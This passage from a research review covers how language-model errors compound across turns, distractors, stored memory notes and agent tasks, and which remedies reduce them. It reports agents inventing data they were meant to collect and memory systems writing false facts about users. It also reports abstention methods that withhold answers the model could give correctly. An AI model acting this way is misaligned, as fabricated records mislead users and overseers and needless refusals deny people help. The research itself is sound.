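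The largest reported effects on factual recall in newer commercial models are also the hardest to interpret. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asked models when public companies were founded, then added irrelevant text and counted how many correct answers became wrong. In one group of questions, GPT-5 originally got about 58% right, and half of those correct answers became wrong. But this measure leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right, and it doesn't account for answers that would have changed without the added text. If GPT-5 had an independent 58% chance of being right each time it answered, 42% of its correct answers would become wrong when it was asked the same question again. Its answers are probably more consistent than that, but the measure can't show how much of the change came from the irrelevant text.

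## How do errors carry over from one step to the next in long tasks?

A model's output becomes part of its context, so an early mistake can give later steps a wrong value, like the bakery's opening date of 1887. It can also make new mistakes more likely, even in steps that don't depend on that value.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these two effects with a running-sum task. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. The prompt supplies all the facts and the procedure, so neither missing knowledge nor poor planning can explain an error.

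Suppose a model makes one mistake on the second turn:

| Turn | Word and number | Correct total | Model's total | Is the model's addition correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | river, −30 | −18 | −8 | No |
| 3 | chair, 7 | −11 | −1 | Yes |

The third total is wrong only because the second one was. Sinha and colleagues' main measure, *turn accuracy*, counts the third turn as correct because −8 + 7 is −1. If turn accuracy falls, the model must be making new mistakes.

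In one test, seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did a multi-turn task without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the growing context or the earlier mistakes caused this fall by replacing the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. Neither length nor difficulty can explain this extra loss, because the task and the number of turns stayed the same. This study isolates the effect of earlier errors better than the others discussed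 here.

Larger models coped better with length but not with errors in the history. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but like smaller models they lost accuracy when the history contained mistakes. The researchers suggest that models continue the pattern they see, just as they learn from worked examples in a prompt, so a history full of wrong sums would teach them to add wrongly. Because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, the chance of an error isn't constant even when every step is equally hard, contrary to the assumption in the independent-error formula.

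Earlier errors did not make reasoning models less accurate in this test. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. One possible reason for the difference is that developers train reasoning models to solve tasks and not just to continue text. Another is that the program removed the reasoning traces of earlier turns from the context. The models' new traces didn't refer to their earlier answers, and an error in an old total can't affect a model that recalculates the total from the words.

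An agent can't always start again like this, for example if it has already deleted a file. The result also applies to mistakes in finished answers, not in a trace the model is still writing. Mistakes in unfinished work lowered accuracy in tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal. But a long trace can still be accurate. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

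### Early guesses in a conversation

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. A model that answers before it hears about the melting will probably say 3 hours, and that answer is still in the context when the last piece arrives.

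Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The models averaged 90% when they got the full instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces over a conversation. The conversation ended as soon as a model gave the right answer, so the models often had several attempts and still did worse. Their best results on a task fell only a little, but the gap between their best and worst results grew a lot. The models proposed solutions too early, guessed at details the user hadn't given yet, and then relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers. Such guesses count as fabricated recall only if the model presents them as facts it remembers.

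This comparison doesn't isolate carry-over, because the user also reveals the information more slowly. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. Both explanations can be true, because a model may misread an incomplete request and then give an answer that keeps the misreading in the context.

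A more direct test is to remove the model's own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers took finished conversations of the same kind, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

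The score rose by 0.069 in a smaller set of 264 conversations. It rose by 0.068 when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply, so the gain doesn't come from a shorter context.

A model's earlier replies therefore do some harm on average, but removing them recovers far less than the 25 points that Laban and Hayashi's models lost. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the average includes conversations that went well. Removing replies that contain useful work can also make the final answer worse.

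Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than it did with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

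These figures are weaker evidence that single replies cause the failures than they seem, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If any small edit had a 10% chance of turning a failure into a success, six edits would succeed at least once 47% of the time. The models always chose the most probable token, which limits random variation, but even a harmless edit changes their input and could change the result. Replacing replies that had nothing to do with the mistake would be a useful comparison.

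### Correct working, wrong answer

A model can also do every step correctly and then report the wrong result. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) calls this a "procedural hallucination". In its example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" letter by letter. In long traces, the model got every letter and the running count right, but gave a final answer of 6 in one case and 8 in another, instead of 3. The 6 matched the number of r's in the whole trace. This error is closest to wrong retrieval, since no step is missing, but the right value is in the context rather than in parametric memory.

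The strawberry count is only an illustration. For their main experiments, the researchers gave models with 2 to 3 billion parameters a simpler task. The prompt assigns the word "apple" to one label and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then asks for the first word. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. Karim and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that a model can still hold the right word when it gives the wrong one:

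- **Reading the word from the model's internal numbers.** With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 20% of the time. When it chose a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a probe on its last layer identified the right one 74% of the time, against 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%.
- **Copying numbers between runs.** The researchers took the output of single components from a run with harmless filler and copied it into a run with misleading filler. Copying the output of one late attention layer in a Gemma model restored 36% of the lead that the right word had lost.
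- **Restating the assignment.** With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. When the filler restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

The first result shows that the information is often present, but not that the model could have used it. The second is better causal evidence because the experiment changed one component and kept the prompt the same. It suggests that misleading filler interferes with late attention. Karim and colleagues also attribute the failures to late MLPs, because copying the MLPs' outputs often reduced the right word's lead. But those outputs came from runs with harmless filler, so they don't explain why the runs with misleading filler failed.

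The third result is the most dramatic but the hardest to interpret, because restating the assignment gives the model the answer again, close to the question. Success therefore doesn't show that the model had kept the original assignment. The researchers designed two controls, one restating something irrelevant and one restating the wrong word, but they report no results for either. Greater distance also doesn't always lower accuracy. On a more natural version of the task, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 33% with no filler to 82% with 2,048 tokens of filler.

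The researchers supplied the values in all of these look-up tests, so the tests show that a model can pick the wrong value from its context. Only the strawberry example shows a model misreporting a value it worked out itself.

### Agents with more to read

An agent's context also fills up with the output of its tools. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, gave agents 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but increased the amount of data the agent had to read, with 75 test cases for each amount. The table shows the share of tasks completed, in percent:

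| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Even with the same instructions, tasks with more courses are harder because there are more exams to find and copy, and one mistake can fail the whole task. Some models also reached their context limits, which were 200,000 tokens for Claude and 130,000 for DeepSeek, and the program then cut off the earliest text. Truncation can't be the main cause for every model, because GPT-5.2 had a limit of 400,000 tokens and Gemini about a million. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the decline comes from earlier errors.

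The individual failures are more informative:

| What the agent did | Closest error |
|---|---|
| Read a machine's vibration as 1.61, then recorded it as 2.46 | Wrong retrieval or an invention |
| Used new column names in a file, although the instructions said to keep the existing ones | Omitted step: it never looked at the existing file |
| Checked the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped | Omitted step: it never fetched the rest |
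| Left out exams that only the emails mentioned | Omitted step: it never used the emails |

The vibration reading fits none of the three errors exactly, because the agent read it from a tool and did not need to remember it from training. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether 2.46 was a real reading from another machine or another time, or whether the agent made it up despite having seen the correct value.

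Agents often seem to stop early. For most models, the number of tool calls rose with the amount of data up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, even though there was more to read. The agents may stop because the context is long, much as reasoning models check their work less after reading pages of Shakespeare. In another test, Claude ran in a framework that let it delegate work to other agents. It used up much of its context on failed attempts, then invented some of the quiz and assignment details it was supposed to collect.

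In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found that tools improved models' results when the context was clean but worsened them when it contained distractors. They attribute the drop to agents trusting noisy tool outputs too readily and carrying distorted conclusions forward. Both causes are plausible, but agents with tools also take more steps and read more text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of carried-over errors from that of the added difficulty.

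Sinha and colleagues looked for errors that carried over between steps in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that repeated or compounding mistakes played a part in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. However, an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. Researchers would have to correct the first mistake and rerun the rest of the task to find out whether it caused the later ones.

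### Actions that contradict the evidence

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld and 30 on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping. They looked at actions that change something, such as placing an order. They called a failure "overlooked" if the action contradicted information already in the context, and "incomplete" if the agent had never obtained the information it needed.

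| Test | Overlooked | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| AppWorld | 10 | 11 | 9 |

These shares are uncertain because they come from so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for overlooked failures is about 49–81% on ALFWorld and 19–51% on AppWorld. A language model also chose the labels for AppWorld.

Most incomplete failures are omitted steps. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from all apps, deleted it from one and never checked the others. In other incomplete failures, the agent makes up a detail, such as assuming that a field is called "card_id" without looking up its real name, "payment_card_id". Overlooked failures are harder to classify because the agent may have used a different piece of information, or it may have acted without checking what it had already seen.

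Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook information when it is many steps back or buried in a long response. That fits the experiments on length and distractors, but the researchers only labelled finished runs and didn't vary the distance or the format. Their labels can show that the information was available, but not why the agent failed to use it.

### Errors in stored notes

Some chatbots keep notes about a user and look them up in later conversations. A mistake in these notes can reappear long after the original conversation has left the context. In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave to questions about long conversations. They traced each error to one of three stages: writing the notes, looking them up or composing the answer.

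When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the errors occurred when the system looked up its notes, for example because it failed to find the right note or ranked a less relevant one above it. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the model should have said so, 97.7% of the errors occurred when the system wrote the notes. In one example from the labelling instructions, a user mentions being stressed at work, and the system records that the user has an anxiety disorder. In another, it records a job at Google that the user never mentioned.

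When the model answers a question at a later stage, it may wrongly use facts from its parametric memory (what it learned in training). If a user asks for their own favourite book and the notes don't mention one, the model may name a popular title such as *Atomic Habits*. If the system later saves that answer in its notes, the error could become part of the user's record.

By these figures, at most 2.3% of the errors on unanswerable questions came from such intrusions, but the true share is probably higher. The language model that labelled the errors first checked whether any stored note, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have led to the answer. If so, it attributed the error to writing and didn't check for other causes. Ha and colleagues also didn't plant false notes in an otherwise correct record, so although their study suggests where errors enter, it doesn't measure how many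 later answers a single false note spoils.

Notes also become wrong when a system fails to update them. On HaluMem, a test of memory systems, six systems missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made, while at most 1.2% of their updates were false. New notes were less reliable, and the five systems with results scored 32–62% on a measure of avoiding unsupported content. A missed update is an omitted step, but its effect later looks like wrong retrieval. If a user moves from Berlin to Amsterdam and the system doesn't update its note, it will keep recalling the Berlin address.

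## What reduces these errors?

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by letting models reason at greater length, training them differently, allowing them to decline to answer, and cleaning up or checking their input. Most of these methods help with one kind of error, and some make another kind worse.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

A reasoning trace can help a model recall a stored fact even when the question needs no intermediate steps. Calderon and colleagues studied WikiProfile facts that models couldn't recall when they answered immediately. With a trace, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of these facts if they had encoded them, but only 5–20% if they hadn't. Reasoning therefore helps much more with wrong retrieval than with fabricated recall.

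Reasoning before answering helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro's recall of facts it had encoded rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Ordinary chat models can gain much less. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemma3-27B recovered only about a fifth of the encoded facts it had missed.

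*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations for why reasoning helps Gemini-2.5-Flash answer simple factual questions such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The first is that extra tokens give the model more room to calculate, whatever they say. The researchers replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of simple questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length itself matters. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

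Real reasoning traces helped more than filler, which suggests that their content matters too. To test this, the researchers listed the facts that each trace mentioned, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the list in a prompt with reasoning turned off. The short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Writing down related facts seems to make the right one easier for the model to recall.

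The model may invent those related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked every intermediate fact with a search engine and found that traces containing a false fact were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could about stored facts, but can learn to do so through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

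### Does more reasoning help when the context is messy?

Reasoning also partly protects against irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues put nonsense words before questions, GPT-4.1 lost 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro. Asking it to write out its reasoning cut that loss by about two-thirds, to 6.4 points. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the loss fell by only about a third, from 11.8 to 7.6 points. Many of the errors on MMLU-Pro, by contrast, are wrong calculations.

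GPT-5.4 became much more stable when its reasoning effort went from none to low. Raising effort from medium to high did not further reduce the worst-tail loss for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made hardly any of the new calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Extra reasoning seems to help a model carry out its steps more than choose them.

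In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found that longer answers were less accurate when the prompt contained hard distractors. They generated five answers to each question, then compared the shortest answers to all the questions with the second shortest, and so on. Harder questions also draw longer answers, but that can't explain the result because every group contained the same questions. Longer answers did worse on all of the test sets with hard distractors, whereas without distractors they did better on two and worse on two others.

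The comparison still doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because the model itself determined how long each attempt was. Suppose the model quickly rules out a distractor in some attempts, but in others it treats the distractor as relevant, writes three times as much and gets the answer wrong. The longer attempts would be less accurate, but stopping them earlier wouldn't necessarily have corrected the answers.

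To separate these possibilities, researchers have to control how much a model reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this and also sorted answers by length. In one of its tests, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. The model has to say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two.

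Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with longer reasoning, both when the researchers asked for more and when they sorted its answers by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it showed no such pattern when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Its long reasoning may have been more a sign of distraction than a cause of errors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable.

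So more reasoning probably did cause errors for Claude. Gema and colleagues read reasoning traces in which models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. But the reasoning budgets came with words such as "ultrathink", which could also have suggested that the question was harder than it looked.

The researchers designed these questions to expose this weakness, and the questions are so easy that more reasoning can hardly improve the answers. Accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer on standard arithmetic tests, including the earlier test by Shi and colleagues, which has an irrelevant sentence in each problem. The evidence favours some reasoning over none for most questions, but it does not support using the highest reasoning setting as a general defence against irrelevant text.

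### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues also trained models to cope with distractors. An ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't show whether a model used the right evidence, ignored it and relied on memory, or guessed. So the researchers added a *rationale-aware reward*, which works like this:

1. Each training prompt contains a question and may also contain a distractor, a hint or both. The hint is a passage of useful background that doesn't state the answer.
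2. The model makes several attempts. As it reasons, it copies or paraphrases the information it finds useful into a marked section.
3. A second model judges whether the final answer is correct, which earns the ordinary *outcome reward*.
4. The judge also compares the marked section with the reference information and gives a second reward if they match.
5. Training makes attempts with higher rewards than the others on the same prompt more likely.

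The researchers compared this method with three others: a prompt designed to help the model find relevant material; *supervised fine-tuning*, which trained the model to imitate example responses containing both the reference information and the answer; and reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B with hard distractors. The middle column gives the harmonic mean that Lee and colleagues report, and the last column gives an ordinary mean calculated from the same 11 scores.

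| Method | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 25.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 31.5 | 40.8 |
| Outcome and rationale-aware rewards | 33.4 | 42.9 |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, and the rationale-aware reward added about two points. For the larger Qwen3-30B, the outcome reward raised the harmonic mean only from 41.6 to 42.3, and adding the rationale-aware reward raised it to 44.4. Supervised fine-tuning made performance worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model losing abilities it already had. Training with both rewards avoided this problem and also improved scores on prompts without distractors.

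However, the untrained score for the smaller model in the table above doesn't match the paper's main results. According to the paper, this model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which scored 32.7 with hard distractors in the main results but 24.6 in the table. The difference is largest on olympiad mathematics (59.3 in the main results against 14.4 in the table) and graduate science (60.7 against 20.8), so the two sets of results must come from different settings or versions of the model. Some of the improvement may therefore be general reasoning ability that the better setting already had, not resistance to distractors.

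The second reward trains a model to pick the right passage from its context, but doesn't directly train it to recall facts stored in its weights. Most distractors in these tests were irrelevant rather than false, so the results don't show whether the same training would protect a model from a wrong date planted in a passage.

### Training on problems with distractors

Supervised training worked much better in GSM-DC, the benchmark of generated arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems and varied the distractors in them. The table shows step accuracy in percent, which requires every step of a solution to be right:

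| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors, up to 15 steps | Tested with distractors, 16–22 steps | Tested without distractors, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Moderate number | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training with many distractors (irrelevant text) more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, without lowering it on clean problems. Training with only a few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by about 15 points, and on the longest problems with distractors, the model did worse than one trained with none.

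The training and test problems came from the same program and used the same sentence templates, so the model may have learned to recognise irrelevant sentences of that form. Lee and colleagues tested their models on tasks that differed from the training data, which may explain why supervised training failed in their study. Even in GSM-DC, the best model solved fewer than one in five problems longer than those it had trained on.

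### Making it pay to say "I don't know"

None of this gives a model a fact it never learned. Rewarding only correct answers may even encourage fabricated recall, for the same reason that a benchmark with no penalty for errors does. To discourage guessing, the reward has to be higher for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer.

Training a model to abstain works best on the errors that are easiest to detect. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, it worked far less often on errors that came from a strong association with the subject, which are harder to detect, than on other errors. If the same rates applied to all of Llama's mistakes, training would remove about three-quarters of them, but associated errors would make up about 40% of the remaining mistakes, up from 16%.

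Prompting has a similar effect. Telling models they could say "I don't know" removed most confabulations but hardly any semantic illusions, and Kim and colleagues found that the remaining confabulations were harder to detect. Detection methods based on uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations without this prompt and 50% with it.

Models that abstain also refuse some questions they could have answered. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, because they classified only answers that were wrong to begin with. In Setiawan's tests, the methods that best resisted misleading passages withheld up to half of the answers that would otherwise have been correct.

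Reasoning should come before the decision to abstain. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 could recall about a fifth of all the facts only with a reasoning trace. If it abstained whenever it couldn't recall a fact immediately, it would decline to answer questions about all of these.

### Removing irrelevant text

The most direct way to reduce these errors is to clean up the context before the model answers. Lee and colleagues tried three methods of *context engineering*, in which a language model revises the prompt, builds up notes or organises what it has learned into a playbook. None clearly improved results when the context contained distractors. The methods often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information that the task needed. The irrelevant text can also distract the model doing the cleaning.

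In another study, Jiang and colleagues ran one of these methods, ACE, with GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, and the share of tasks completed fell from 63.7% to 21.8%. But ACE carries over lessons from earlier tasks, so we can infer little from this result about a filter that only deletes irrelevant passages.

Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on how messy the context is. Suppose each hard distractor has an independent 2% chance of causing an error, and a filter removes 90% of the distractors but loses the needed passage 5% of the time:

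| Distractors in the context | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98^50 ≈ 36% | 0.95 × 0.98^5 ≈ 86% |
| 2 | 0.98^2 ≈ 96% | about 0.95 × 0.98^0.2 ≈ 95% |

The filter helps a lot with 50 distractors but does slightly more harm than good with two. The harm is greater when a question needs several passages, because the filter is more likely to drop at least one of them. If the answer depends on four passages and the filter keeps each one 95% of the time, it keeps all four only about 81% of the time.

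Deleting irrelevant text works better than hiding it. In the length experiments by Du and colleagues, filler lowered accuracy even when it was masked, and switching off entrainment heads restored little of the accuracy lost to distractors.

The position of the question also matters and is easy to change. In NoisyBench, old chat messages did the most harm when they came after the question, because models tended to answer the last message they saw. Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question last.

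### Bringing evidence back before an action

Instead of removing what an agent doesn't need, a program can repeat what it does need. ACCORD, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, steps in whenever an agent is about to change something, for example by placing an order or deleting an email. A second agent then takes over:

1. It searches the record of the task for facts that bear on the proposed action.
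2. If something is missing, it looks it up without changing anything, for example by viewing the shopping cart.
3. It checks the details of the action against these facts and the user's instructions.
4. It either approves the action or blocks it. If it blocks the action, it adds the conflicting evidence to the first agent's context, and the first agent tries again.

In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already contains other items. An agent that orders the whole cart has omitted the step of checking its contents. With ACCORD, the agent sees the contents and removes the extra items before ordering.

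ACCORD also adds two instructions to the first agent's prompt, so Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table gives the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed, in percent:

| Method | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Instruction to explore the apps first | 61.9 | – |
| Instruction to inspect content instead of assuming it | 69.6 | 54.2 |
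| Both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Both instructions and the second agent (ACCORD) | 78.0 | 62.6 |

The full system raised completion of the harder tasks by 20.6 points, 18.4 of which came from the two instructions alone. The second agent helped more on the ordinary tasks, adding 6 points. Exploring at the start didn't help on its own, perhaps because the agent doesn't yet know which details it will need, and what it finds may be far back in the context by the time it acts.

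Stronger models also benefited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 84.2% of the harder tasks with ACCORD and 73.4% without it. On ALFWorld's household tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 85 of 109 with ACCORD and 77 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACCORD requires extra model calls and lookups before every action that changes something.

These instructions succeeded where prompting failed in NoisyBench, probably because the AppWorld agents could look for missing information. The models in NoisyBench could only be prompted to make better use of the context they already had.

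### Checking each step separately

Having a model review its own work often fails if the review adds no new information. Jiang and colleagues tested Self-Refine, a method in which the agent criticises and revises each action before carrying it out. With Self-Refine, GPT-5-mini completed 60.1% of AppWorld's ordinary tasks, compared with 63.7% without it, and 62.4% of ALFWorld's tasks, compared with 70.6%. The agent often confidently rejected a good action because of a wrong assumption about the apps. Telling reasoning models to check everything again had mixed results when their context contained pages of Shakespeare.

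A separately trained checker did better in GSM-DC. Yang and colleagues took correct solutions, inserted irrelevant quantities and arithmetic mistakes into some of them, and trained a *process reward model* to score partial solutions. They then used it to guide a *tree search*. At each step, the language model generates several possible continuations, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. The search can therefore drop a wrong step instead of keeping it in the context for every later step.

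On problems with more than 15 steps, the search raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% for the model trained with many distractors. The largest gain, 6.3 points, was for the model trained with a moderate number, which started at 7.2%. On problems of familiar length, the gains were between 0.5 and 4.3 points. The search requires the model to write and score many steps that it then throws away. The checker learned from artificial mistakes in one kind of problem, so it would need new training data for other subjects.

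For factual questions, a checker can test the facts in a reasoning trace instead of its steps. When Gekhman and colleagues simulated generating several traces and prioritizing those without false statements, accuracy improved. But their checker looked up every fact with a search engine, and anyone who can do that could usually search for the answer directly. Such checks might be more useful during training, where developers could use them to reward a model for recalling true facts on the way to an answer.

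### Why one remedy is not enough

A model that uses 1887 in the bakery question has probably also stored 1889, so longer reasoning may retrieve the right date. Reasoning can't recover a date the model never learned, such as the completion date of a small-town water tower. In that case, the model needs a reliable source or should say that it doesn't have the answer. A model that fails to subtract the two years of closure already has every fact it needs, and should check its calculation against the question. Declining to answer would mean giving up on a question it could get right, and a web search would only add more dates to its context.

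Some remedies for one error make another more likely. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recall a stored fact, but also more chances to invent one and build on it if nothing is stored. Steering a model towards its memory makes it less likely to be misled by false passages, but worse at using true ones.

Developers therefore need to identify the type of error before they choose a remedy, but many studies don't. Kim and colleagues audited hallucination papers and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of these, 11% of all the papers, had never tested whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would remove the errors. Some of the models may already have stored the facts, in which case the added documents gave them information they didn't need and introduced new distractors.
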